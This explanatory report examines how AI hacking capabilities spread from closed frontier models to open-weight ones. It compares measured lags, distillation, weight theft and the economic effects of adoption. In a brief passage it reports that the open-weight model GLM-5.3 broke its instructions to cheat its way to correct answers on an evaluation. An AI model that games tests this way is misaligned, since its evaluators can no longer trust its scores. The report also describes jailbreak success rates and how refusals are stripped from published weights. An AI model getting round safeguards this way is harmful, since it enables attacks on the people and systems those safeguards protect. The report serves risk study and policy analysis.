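# Can frontier AI capabilities spread through the world without security crises and economic disruption?

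## What is the question, and what would count as a crisis?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Other developers usually match a frontier model's abilities later and at lower cost, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Meanwhile, businesses, public bodies and households adopt AI. Whether all this can happen without security crises and economic disruption depends largely on how long new abilities take to spread and how long the affected institutions take to adjust.

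Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that in effect make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so outsiders can use the models only through the developer's service, if at all. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training code and data.

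Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse some things, such as writing malware. They also monitor the service through which people use a closed model, filter dangerous answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Once a model's weights are public, developers can't supervise people who run it themselves. Anyone with the weights can also often undo the trained refusals with little effort, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open-weight models also have advantages. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and programmers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect.

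### Proliferation and adoption

Writers on AI use the word "diffusion" for two processes that need separate names. Proliferation is the spread of a given capability to more holders, whatever they do with it. Hacking ability is a recent example. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a closed model with restricted access, in June 2026, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The British institute AISI tested both on new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability, and found that they performed about equally well (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Within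 five months, anyone could download a model with about the same hacking ability as the restricted one. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the test is evidence that the capability has spread and much weaker evidence about what it could do to a well-protected company.

Adoption is the use of AI in the regular work of firms, governments and households. A hospital adopts AI when a model drafts the medical notes every day, instead of doctors typing them up, and somebody is responsible for checking them. The hospital can buy this service from the developer of a closed model on the day the model comes out, without holding any weights. But getting approval from the lawyers, connecting the model to the records system and setting up new routines for the staff all take time. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for rapid diffusion,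 it cites the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. User counts like this are a poor measure of adoption, because a person can try a chatbot without reorganising any work.

Proliferation can therefore far outpace adoption. For example, a criminal gang can download a hacking model and use it without having to satisfy any procurement rules. Adoption can also outpace proliferation if millions of firms come to rely on a few closed models whose weights never leave their developers.

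### The argument from speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI will soon give humanity enormous power and that it is deeply unclear whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the security risk more specifically. She sets out an argument, common among people who work on AI safety, that advanced coding and research abilities could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that society cannot currently stop them reliably. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the usual conclusion that the only remedy is to keep models with these abilities out of circulation indefinitely.

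With the economic worry added, the reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities do serious harm if many people hold them, or if workplaces adopt them very quickly.
2. Such a capability reaches many holders, or many workplaces, within a time L of its first appearance.
3. Institutions need a time R to adapt to it.
4. R is longer than L.

If all four are true, there is a period of length R − L in which the capability is widespread and the institutions are not ready, and crises follow.

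Strictly, the conclusion also requires that somebody uses the capability harmfully during that period. Toner's remark about willing attackers supplies this premise for security. Economic disruption doesn't require ill will, since an employer who cuts staff to keep up with a competitor is enough. The premises also concern a fixed level of ability, not the frontier. A few companies may always have the best model, but what matters is how soon many people can, say, break into a power company's network.

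A 2017 episode that did not involve AI followed the same pattern. The United States National Security Agency had developed software for breaking into Windows computers. Thieves obtained it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it online in April. On 12 May, hackers released WannaCry, a self-spreading worm built on the stolen software. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports that it hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. Microsoft had issued a fix in March. A tool that only a few people had held was used in a worldwide attack within about a month of its publication, while many organisations needed more than two months to install the fix.

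### Why the security and economic versions can come apart

In the security version, L is the time until people who want to do damage can get hold of the capability. It is close to the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one, which for hacking is now a matter of months. R is the time defenders need, which varies widely. A large bank may fix a vulnerability in days, while a small water company with old equipment and no security staff may need years. Because attackers can choose their targets, the relevant R is that of the slowest institution whose failure would do wide damage, not the average.

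In the economic version, L runs until a large share of employers have changed how they work. R covers the time that displaced workers need to find other jobs and that governments need to change benefits, training and taxes. Unlike in security, totals matter here, because one law firm dismissing its junior staff overnight causes no shock but thousands doing so within the same two years might. Estimates of L also vary far more than they do for hacking. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability and the work of reorganising a company, which better models do not remove. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the opposing argument that sufficiently capable systems could overcome the bottlenecks to their own deployment, which would make the historical record a bad guide.

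So one version can hold while the other fails. Criminals could get hacking models within months, before hospitals are prepared, even if offices take twenty years to reorganise around AI. Or software companies could repair flaws almost as fast as anyone finds them, while employers shed clerical workers faster than other employers hire them. The two versions are connected, however, because defenders have to adopt AI too. The slow procurement that protects jobs in a hospital also delays its new security software. Slow adoption therefore lengthens both the economic L, which is reassuring, and the security R, which is worrying.

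Critics of the argument attack it at different points:

- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt premise 2 for the economy, because they expect transformative effects to take decades.
- Those who think that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers doubt premise 1 for security, a question that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open.
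- Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, doubts premise 1 for the economy, on the grounds that capitalist societies are "very good at recreating jobs", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reject the fatalism in premise 4, since they think that institutions can prepare deliberately and so shorten R.

Dimon's precedents were agriculture, electricity and the internet, but Amodei said in the same Fortune article that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and so puts more strain on the system than usual. An economy that found new work for farm labourers over several generations might not do so for accountants over five years. Preparation may also be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in pedestrian collisions and in smoking in the United Kingdom as successful adaptations, but both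 took decades. Toner proposes starting early, in what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available.

### A yardstick for security

The conclusion that "crises follow" can't be tested while "crisis" can mean anything from a bad week at one company to a national emergency. Bernardi and colleagues describe a sequence in which a capability is developed, becomes available to users, and is put to a harmful use, which causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. If criminals break into an arms manufacturer's files, that is an initial harm. The damage that results depends on what happens next, such as whether a foreign army buys the files. An incident is an initial harm of this kind. Calling something a crisis is a claim about its impact, and past events give some idea of the scale.

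One security firm, quoted by Johnson, estimated that WannaCry cost more than $1 billion in its first four days. Cyence, a company that models such risks, put the total at $4 billion. The attack also forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June 2017, when Russian military intelligence aimed the malicious software at Ukraine and it spread around the world. The White House said in a statement printed by Insurance Journal (2018) that NotPetya caused "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas". The official American estimate was $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping line Maersk about $300 million.

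On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. No attacker was involved. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest companies in the United States by revenue, including every airline on the list. The $5.4 billion estimate comes from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance company Parametrix. It covers only direct losses and excludes Microsoft, smaller firms and everyone abroad, so the full cost was higher.

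These sums are smaller than estimates of ordinary yearly losses. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, a year without an attack like WannaCry or NotPetya. That is roughly six to eleven times what NotPetya cost worldwide. Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates catastrophe losses for insurers, counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each costing at least $800 million in 2023 prices and affecting more than one company. They averaged $14.8 billion, more than NotPetya cost. WannaCry and NotPetya together did about a fifth of the economic damage of Hurricane Ida in 2021. Johansmeyer concludes that people exaggerate the danger, but he acknowledges that the data are weak because many of the estimates come from news sites and company blogs that give no method.

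None of these sources defines when an incident becomes a crisis, so this report uses a working definition. A security crisis is an event, or a series of connected events within twelve months, that does at least $100 billion of damage beyond the ordinary level, cuts off an essential service such as power, water, payments or hospital care for millions of people for more than a week, or kills hundreds of people. The dollar threshold is close to the $108 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina and the $121.4 billion that an extreme cyberattack might cost the United States in a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cyence. Both figures appear in *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina* (Shen, 2017). The definition includes deaths and lost services because a pathogen, or an attack on a hospital system, could do terrible harm while causing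 relatively little financial damage.

By this measure, WannaCry, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage were serious incidents but not crises. Johansmeyer puts the damage from the email worms SoBig and MyDoom, which struck in August 2003 and January 2004, at $65.2 billion and $66.6 billion. Together they would pass the threshold, yet few people remember that winter as a crisis. The most likely explanation is that the estimates are too high. A damage figure should count towards the threshold only if others can inspect its method.

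To support the argument from speed, a crisis must not only be large enough but also have been caused or made much worse by the spread of AI. This is a test of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Another CrowdStrike outage, however large, would not be evidence about proliferation.

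### A yardstick for the economy

Economic damage is easier to measure, because governments count jobs every month. In an ordinary recession, such as the US recession of 2001, unemployment rises by two or three percentage points and falls back within a few years. Central banks and unemployment insurance exist to deal with such downturns.

The "China shock", economists' name for the effect of surging Chinese imports on US manufacturing from the 1990s onwards, was a different kind of event. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that it led to the loss of between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. Spread over twelve years and a workforce of well over 100 million, the loss hardly changed the national unemployment rate. But it was concentrated in particular towns, many of which still had depressed employment more than a decade later. Even Dimon, who is otherwise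 optimistic, makes an exception for the town that "loses a factory".

The financial crisis of 2008 was broad and fast. American unemployment rose from 5% at the end of 2007 to 10% in October 2009, employers cut nearly nine million jobs, and total employment did not recover until 2014.

The economic thresholds in the table are also provisional. They use American figures, which other countries can scale to their own size. A loss counts only if it comes from the adoption of AI.

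| Level | Security | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trouble | Incidents that their victims absorb, up to the size of NotPetya or somewhat above | Unemployment up by two or three points, with recovery in a few years |
| Shock | No separate level | About two million jobs lost within five years in particular occupations or places, with most of those affected unable to find comparable work |
| Crisis | $100 billion of extra damage in a year, a long failure of essential services for millions, or hundreds of deaths | Unemployment up by five points within two years |

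The middle row matters because a shock can fail to show up in national statistics. Five years is deliberately shorter than the China shock lasted, because the worry about AI is speed. Job counts would also miss the harm if AI held down wages without causing dismissals. Unemployment would stay low while the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, fell.

A collapse in AI companies' share prices would not count as a crisis here, even if it led to a recession as deep as the one in 2008. Investors have bet on rapid adoption, and the most obvious way they could lose that bet is if adoption is slow.

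## How do capabilities spread beyond the laboratory that built them, and how fast?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was also good at building exploits.

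Capabilities spread beyond the laboratory that built them by five routes. Another developer can work out how to reproduce them, or publish the weights of a model that has them. Someone can steal the original model's weights or train a new model on its answers. The original developer can also sell access to the model.

### Independent replication

OpenAI matched most of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports on a test involving a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 well before April, so the one-month gap shows how close the two companies were rather than how long copying takes.

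Developers with smaller budgets can catch up because training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes this to chips that do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

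A simple formula describes the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years from now, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. With g = 6, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three.

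The result depends heavily on g. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. That implies a g of about 3.2, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, the $100 million model would still cost about $3.2 million after three years, roughly seven times as much as in the first calculation. But g could also be higher than 6 once hardware is included. Machine-learning chips have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, which would raise a g of 6 to about 8.5.

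The formula covers only the computing power for one successful training run. A newcomer also has to pay for salaries, data and the failed experiments that come before it. The formula also assumes that followers know the improved methods, although leading companies keep some of theirs secret. As Pilz and colleagues point out, algorithms usually improve through separate innovations, so the cost falls in steps and a smooth curve is a poor guide to the next six months. And g describes AI ability in general, so the cost of hacking ability in particular could fall faster or slower.

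### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the price of a fixed capability the access effect. Each year, more organisations can afford to train a model at a given level. The same gain in efficiency also gives everyone a better model for the same budget, which they call the performance effect. If g is again 6, a company with $17 million will be able to train today's $100 million model a year from now. A company that still has $100 million will stay ahead, because it will be able to train a model that would cost $600 million today.

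Under these assumptions, if the leader spends r times as much as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log r / log g years. With g = 6, that is about five months if the leader spends twice as much, 15 months if ten times as much, and two and a half years if a hundred times as much. So a large company can follow closely, while hobbyists would need years to train such a model themselves and get recent capabilities mainly because somebody richer gives them away.

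Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers have equal access to better methods, and that each uses only the models it trains itself. But the leaders have kept raising their spending, which lengthens their lead. Followers can shorten that lead by using the routes described below to skip much of the work.

The leaders' advantage can also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model achieves nothing more in practice. Face recognition, for example, already has very low error rates on some tests. Breaking into a small company that hasn't updated its software for years may be near such a ceiling too. Once a freely available model can do it, a much better closed model helps that company only if somebody uses the better model to defend it.

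Replication is slow for anyone who lacks chips, experienced engineers or knowledge of unpublished methods. Once a competitor has learned how to build something, nobody can take that knowledge away. But if the competitor keeps its model closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, the capability has reached only one more company, and that company can refuse customers.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can get the model without paying for its training. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets people use, change and resell them.

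Only the developer's own decisions hold back the release of a model's weights, and so far the delays have been short. Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held the weights back for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

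Moonshot also said it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this unusual for a model launch. Reducing the ability is a more promising precaution than training the model to refuse, because a missing skill is harder to recover than one the model declines to use. The reduction isn't permanent, though, because people who have the weights can train the model further, including on hacking. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own download page but not other people's copies.

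### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Within weeks, the student can gain capabilities that took the teacher's developer much longer to build.

The answers used to train a student model are cheap. By Willison's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Ten billion tokens of its answers would therefore cost about $200,000, or 0.2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The student's developer still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it.

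A teacher model can slow distillation by refusing to answer. The Decoder conjectures that this is why Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did well on standard benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. Later events suggest that blocking answers at most delays the spread of hacking skills. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios, and Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, according to Maier. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so the model doesn't need a teacher to show it a finished exploit.

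A company that notices distillation can close the accounts involved. It cannot remove what the student has already learned.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, though the break-in itself costs money. The files are large but easy to move. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes, which an internet connection of one gigabit per second can carry in under seven hours. Developers can make theft harder by encrypting the weights, giving few employees access to them and limiting how much data can leave the building where the weights are stored.

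Nobody can undo the theft of a model once copies are circulating, as with the American hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers put online in 2017. But a spy agency or criminal gang would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself. It would then have a frontier model with no lag, and the theft would not show up in any of the measurements below.

### Paid access

For most people, the quickest way to use a new capability is to buy it. Customers of a closed model get it on the day of release, for a few dollars per million tokens, and need no chips of their own. The developer's safeguards are the barrier to criminal use. OpenAI tested its Astra model on a set of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look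 risky and monitors more of their conversations. About one request in twelve still succeeded in the Astra test, so a patient attacker may get through, but each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice and close the account.

Paid access is the only one of the five routes that a developer or government can largely reverse. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, and on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, as Martin reports. Neither would have been possible with a published model. But closing an account doesn't return stolen files or erase a student model.

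### The measured lag

Published weights are the hardest kind of release to control, so researchers have focused on measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They usually test an open-weight model, find the closed model that did equally well, and count the months between their release dates.

AISI used this method in July 2026 and estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the range come from different tests. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner exercises to problems that require an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. AISI then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first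 to complete and that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A model can also stall on a range because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. An American government team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

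Later in July the two government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it well behind the top American models. The results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build an exploit for a known vulnerability. The most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 samples, while the best models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

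This could be consistent with the four-to-seven-month estimate, because a lag of a few months can produce a large gap in scores. Closed models had made an exceptionally large jump in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model four to seven months behind in July would have matched closed models from before the jump but scored far below those from after it. AISI had warned that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

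GLM-5.3 was the first sign that Mythos Preview's capabilities would spread beyond the laboratory that built it. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived, because GLM-5.3 was also good at building exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 came less than five months after Mythos Preview. The researchers also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

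Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous. That is a reason to look for outside confirmation, and some exists. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. AISI had reported in July that refusals hardly hindered its tests of other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and the testers simply asked again. The comparison with Claude also matters less than it seems, because people who have the weights can train the refusals out. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mostly have stopped users who lack the skill to do that.

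In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag for the same model. On an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch's index therefore places GLM-5.3 before the April jump, while Anthropic's assessment places it after. A likely reason for the difference is that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, which would help it more with building exploits than on a broad index.

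AISI's finding, published on 8 December, that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in cyber tests strengthens the evidence that frontier cyber capabilities have spread to open-weight models. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three cyber ranges used. On the first, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, the model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On a harder version, the model starts outside without a password and can attack only a public website. Kimi completed this version once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 reached step 21 at best. Neither model completed the third range.

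Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42, but this figure leaves out the failed attempts. If those cost about the same, each success cost around $140 on the first range, where Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts, and around $420 on the harder one. Either sum is trivial for a criminal gang. With only ten attempts per model, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the two models.

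The lag of about five months between the two models is within the range AISI estimated in July, and AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". However, the level of ability that becomes available after that lag has changed.

### The frontier moves on

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to solve a range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published a week before the Kimi results, reports that both OpenAI models found one every time.

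| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test, so an ordinary subscriber could not expect the same results.

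This is an example of the performance effect, since the leaders had already moved well past the old capability when it reached the public. The results also show that the public may get little warning of a new level of ability. OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol to always solving it with GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight developers make the same step, the change could be just as abrupt. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

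### How far to trust the measurements

All these estimates come from tests, and real targets are harder in some ways. AISI's ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Models may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges graded "hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top grade.

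Scores can mislead in other ways as well. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model carried out some multistage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it broke its instructions to reach correct answers, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that cheats on a test may be less capable than its score suggests. (For a burglar, of course, a tool that ignores the rules may be perfectly satisfactory.)

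If a benchmark is too easy for open and closed models alike, the measured lag between them can still be right. Inflated scores make the lag look too short only if followers tune their models to public benchmarks more than the leaders do. AISI's new ranges are a reasonable guard against this, since nobody could have trained on them beforehand. The abilities also extend beyond tests. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to compromise six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing power.

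The lag also varies by field, though CAISI and Epoch AI differ on whether it is longer for hacking or for general abilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, since its general abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking, but an average of only four months for the best open-weight models on its general index since January 2026. It had earlier estimated the general lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

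A model can catch up in general capability while remaining far behind at hacking. Willison noted that when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it scored 55 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. At hacking, however, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Kimi solved it in none. Measuring the general lag is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the particular capability that causes concern. For the same reason, the hacking results can't establish how quickly dangerous biological knowledge spreads.

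The true lag is longer than the measured one because closed developers test models internally before releasing them, and keep some back. A capability therefore exists before its first public test. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes this caveat to Epoch itself. If a company has a model for three months before anyone outside can test it, a measured lag of five months means a true lag of eight. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if the developer tells them what is coming or lets them use the model. Hospitals and water companies that learn of the capability on release day have only five months to prepare.

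The last qualification is that running these models can take a lot of hardware. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 22 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes apiece, and no hobbyist has that many at home. GLM-5.3 is far smaller, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and its weights would fit on three such chips. Compression can reduce the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

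Attackers don't need to own the chips, however. They can rent them by the hour, or pay a company that runs open-weight models for its customers. In July AISI put the cost of a long, 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on the range. Companies that host open-weight models could watch for misuse, much as developers of closed models do. An attacker who wants to avoid these companies would have to rent or buy a few powerful servers. Many individuals couldn't afford that, but most organised criminal groups could, as could any government with a serious hacking programme.

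## Do widely available hacking models favour attackers or defenders?

Both thieves and the owners of computer systems can use hacking models. Fasano and colleagues warned about GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but acknowledged that its abilities also help defenders. Which side gains more depends largely on what happens to a software flaw after somebody finds it.

Attackers break in through software flaws more often than through any other single route, such as stolen passwords or emails that trick employees. Hive Security (2026), citing a yearly report by the telecommunications company Verizon, reports that 31% of breaches start with these flaws.

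### The life of a software flaw

A software flaw begins as a programmer's mistake, which may go unnoticed for years. Then somebody discovers and reports it, the developers write and release a fix, and users install it. Cheap AI labour helps defenders most early in this sequence and attackers most towards the end.

Attackers have traditionally had the advantage in finding software flaws, because they could spend months looking for one while defenders had to find them all. Firefox has millions of lines of code, and a single undiscovered flaw can be enough for an attack, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains. AI makes flaws easier to find for both sides. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. Defenders benefit more, because they can search new code before they release it. If they keep their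 source code private, attackers have to work from the compiled program, which is much harder to read.

Defenders can also get the best models first. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking, so such a head start lasts about that long. But volunteers who maintain a small piece of software may never get approval, and a free model such as GLM-5.3 may be the first good one they can use.

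An attacker who finds a flaw can start to exploit it immediately, but a defender who finds one in somebody else's software must report it and convince the people who maintain it. Claude found one flaw in twenty minutes, and three researchers at Anthropic then confirmed it before the company filed a report. Models can write reports too, but some will be wrong. Maintainers have to read them all, so AI may make reporting and review slower for a small project.

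Only defenders need to write fixes, so they benefit when models can do this work cheaply. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes for them. Programmers still have to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything else.

The advantage shifts to attackers once a fix becomes public. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw was fixed, then target anyone who hasn't installed the update. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix in source code and its arrival on users' machines. AI can help defenders test updates faster, but a hospital still has to delay an update if installing it means restarting a machine that must keep running.

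### Turning fixes into attacks

The patch gap used to be less dangerous because reconstructing a flaw from its fix took experts a long time. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far AI shortens this work. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. The median fix had been public for 19 days before users could get it.

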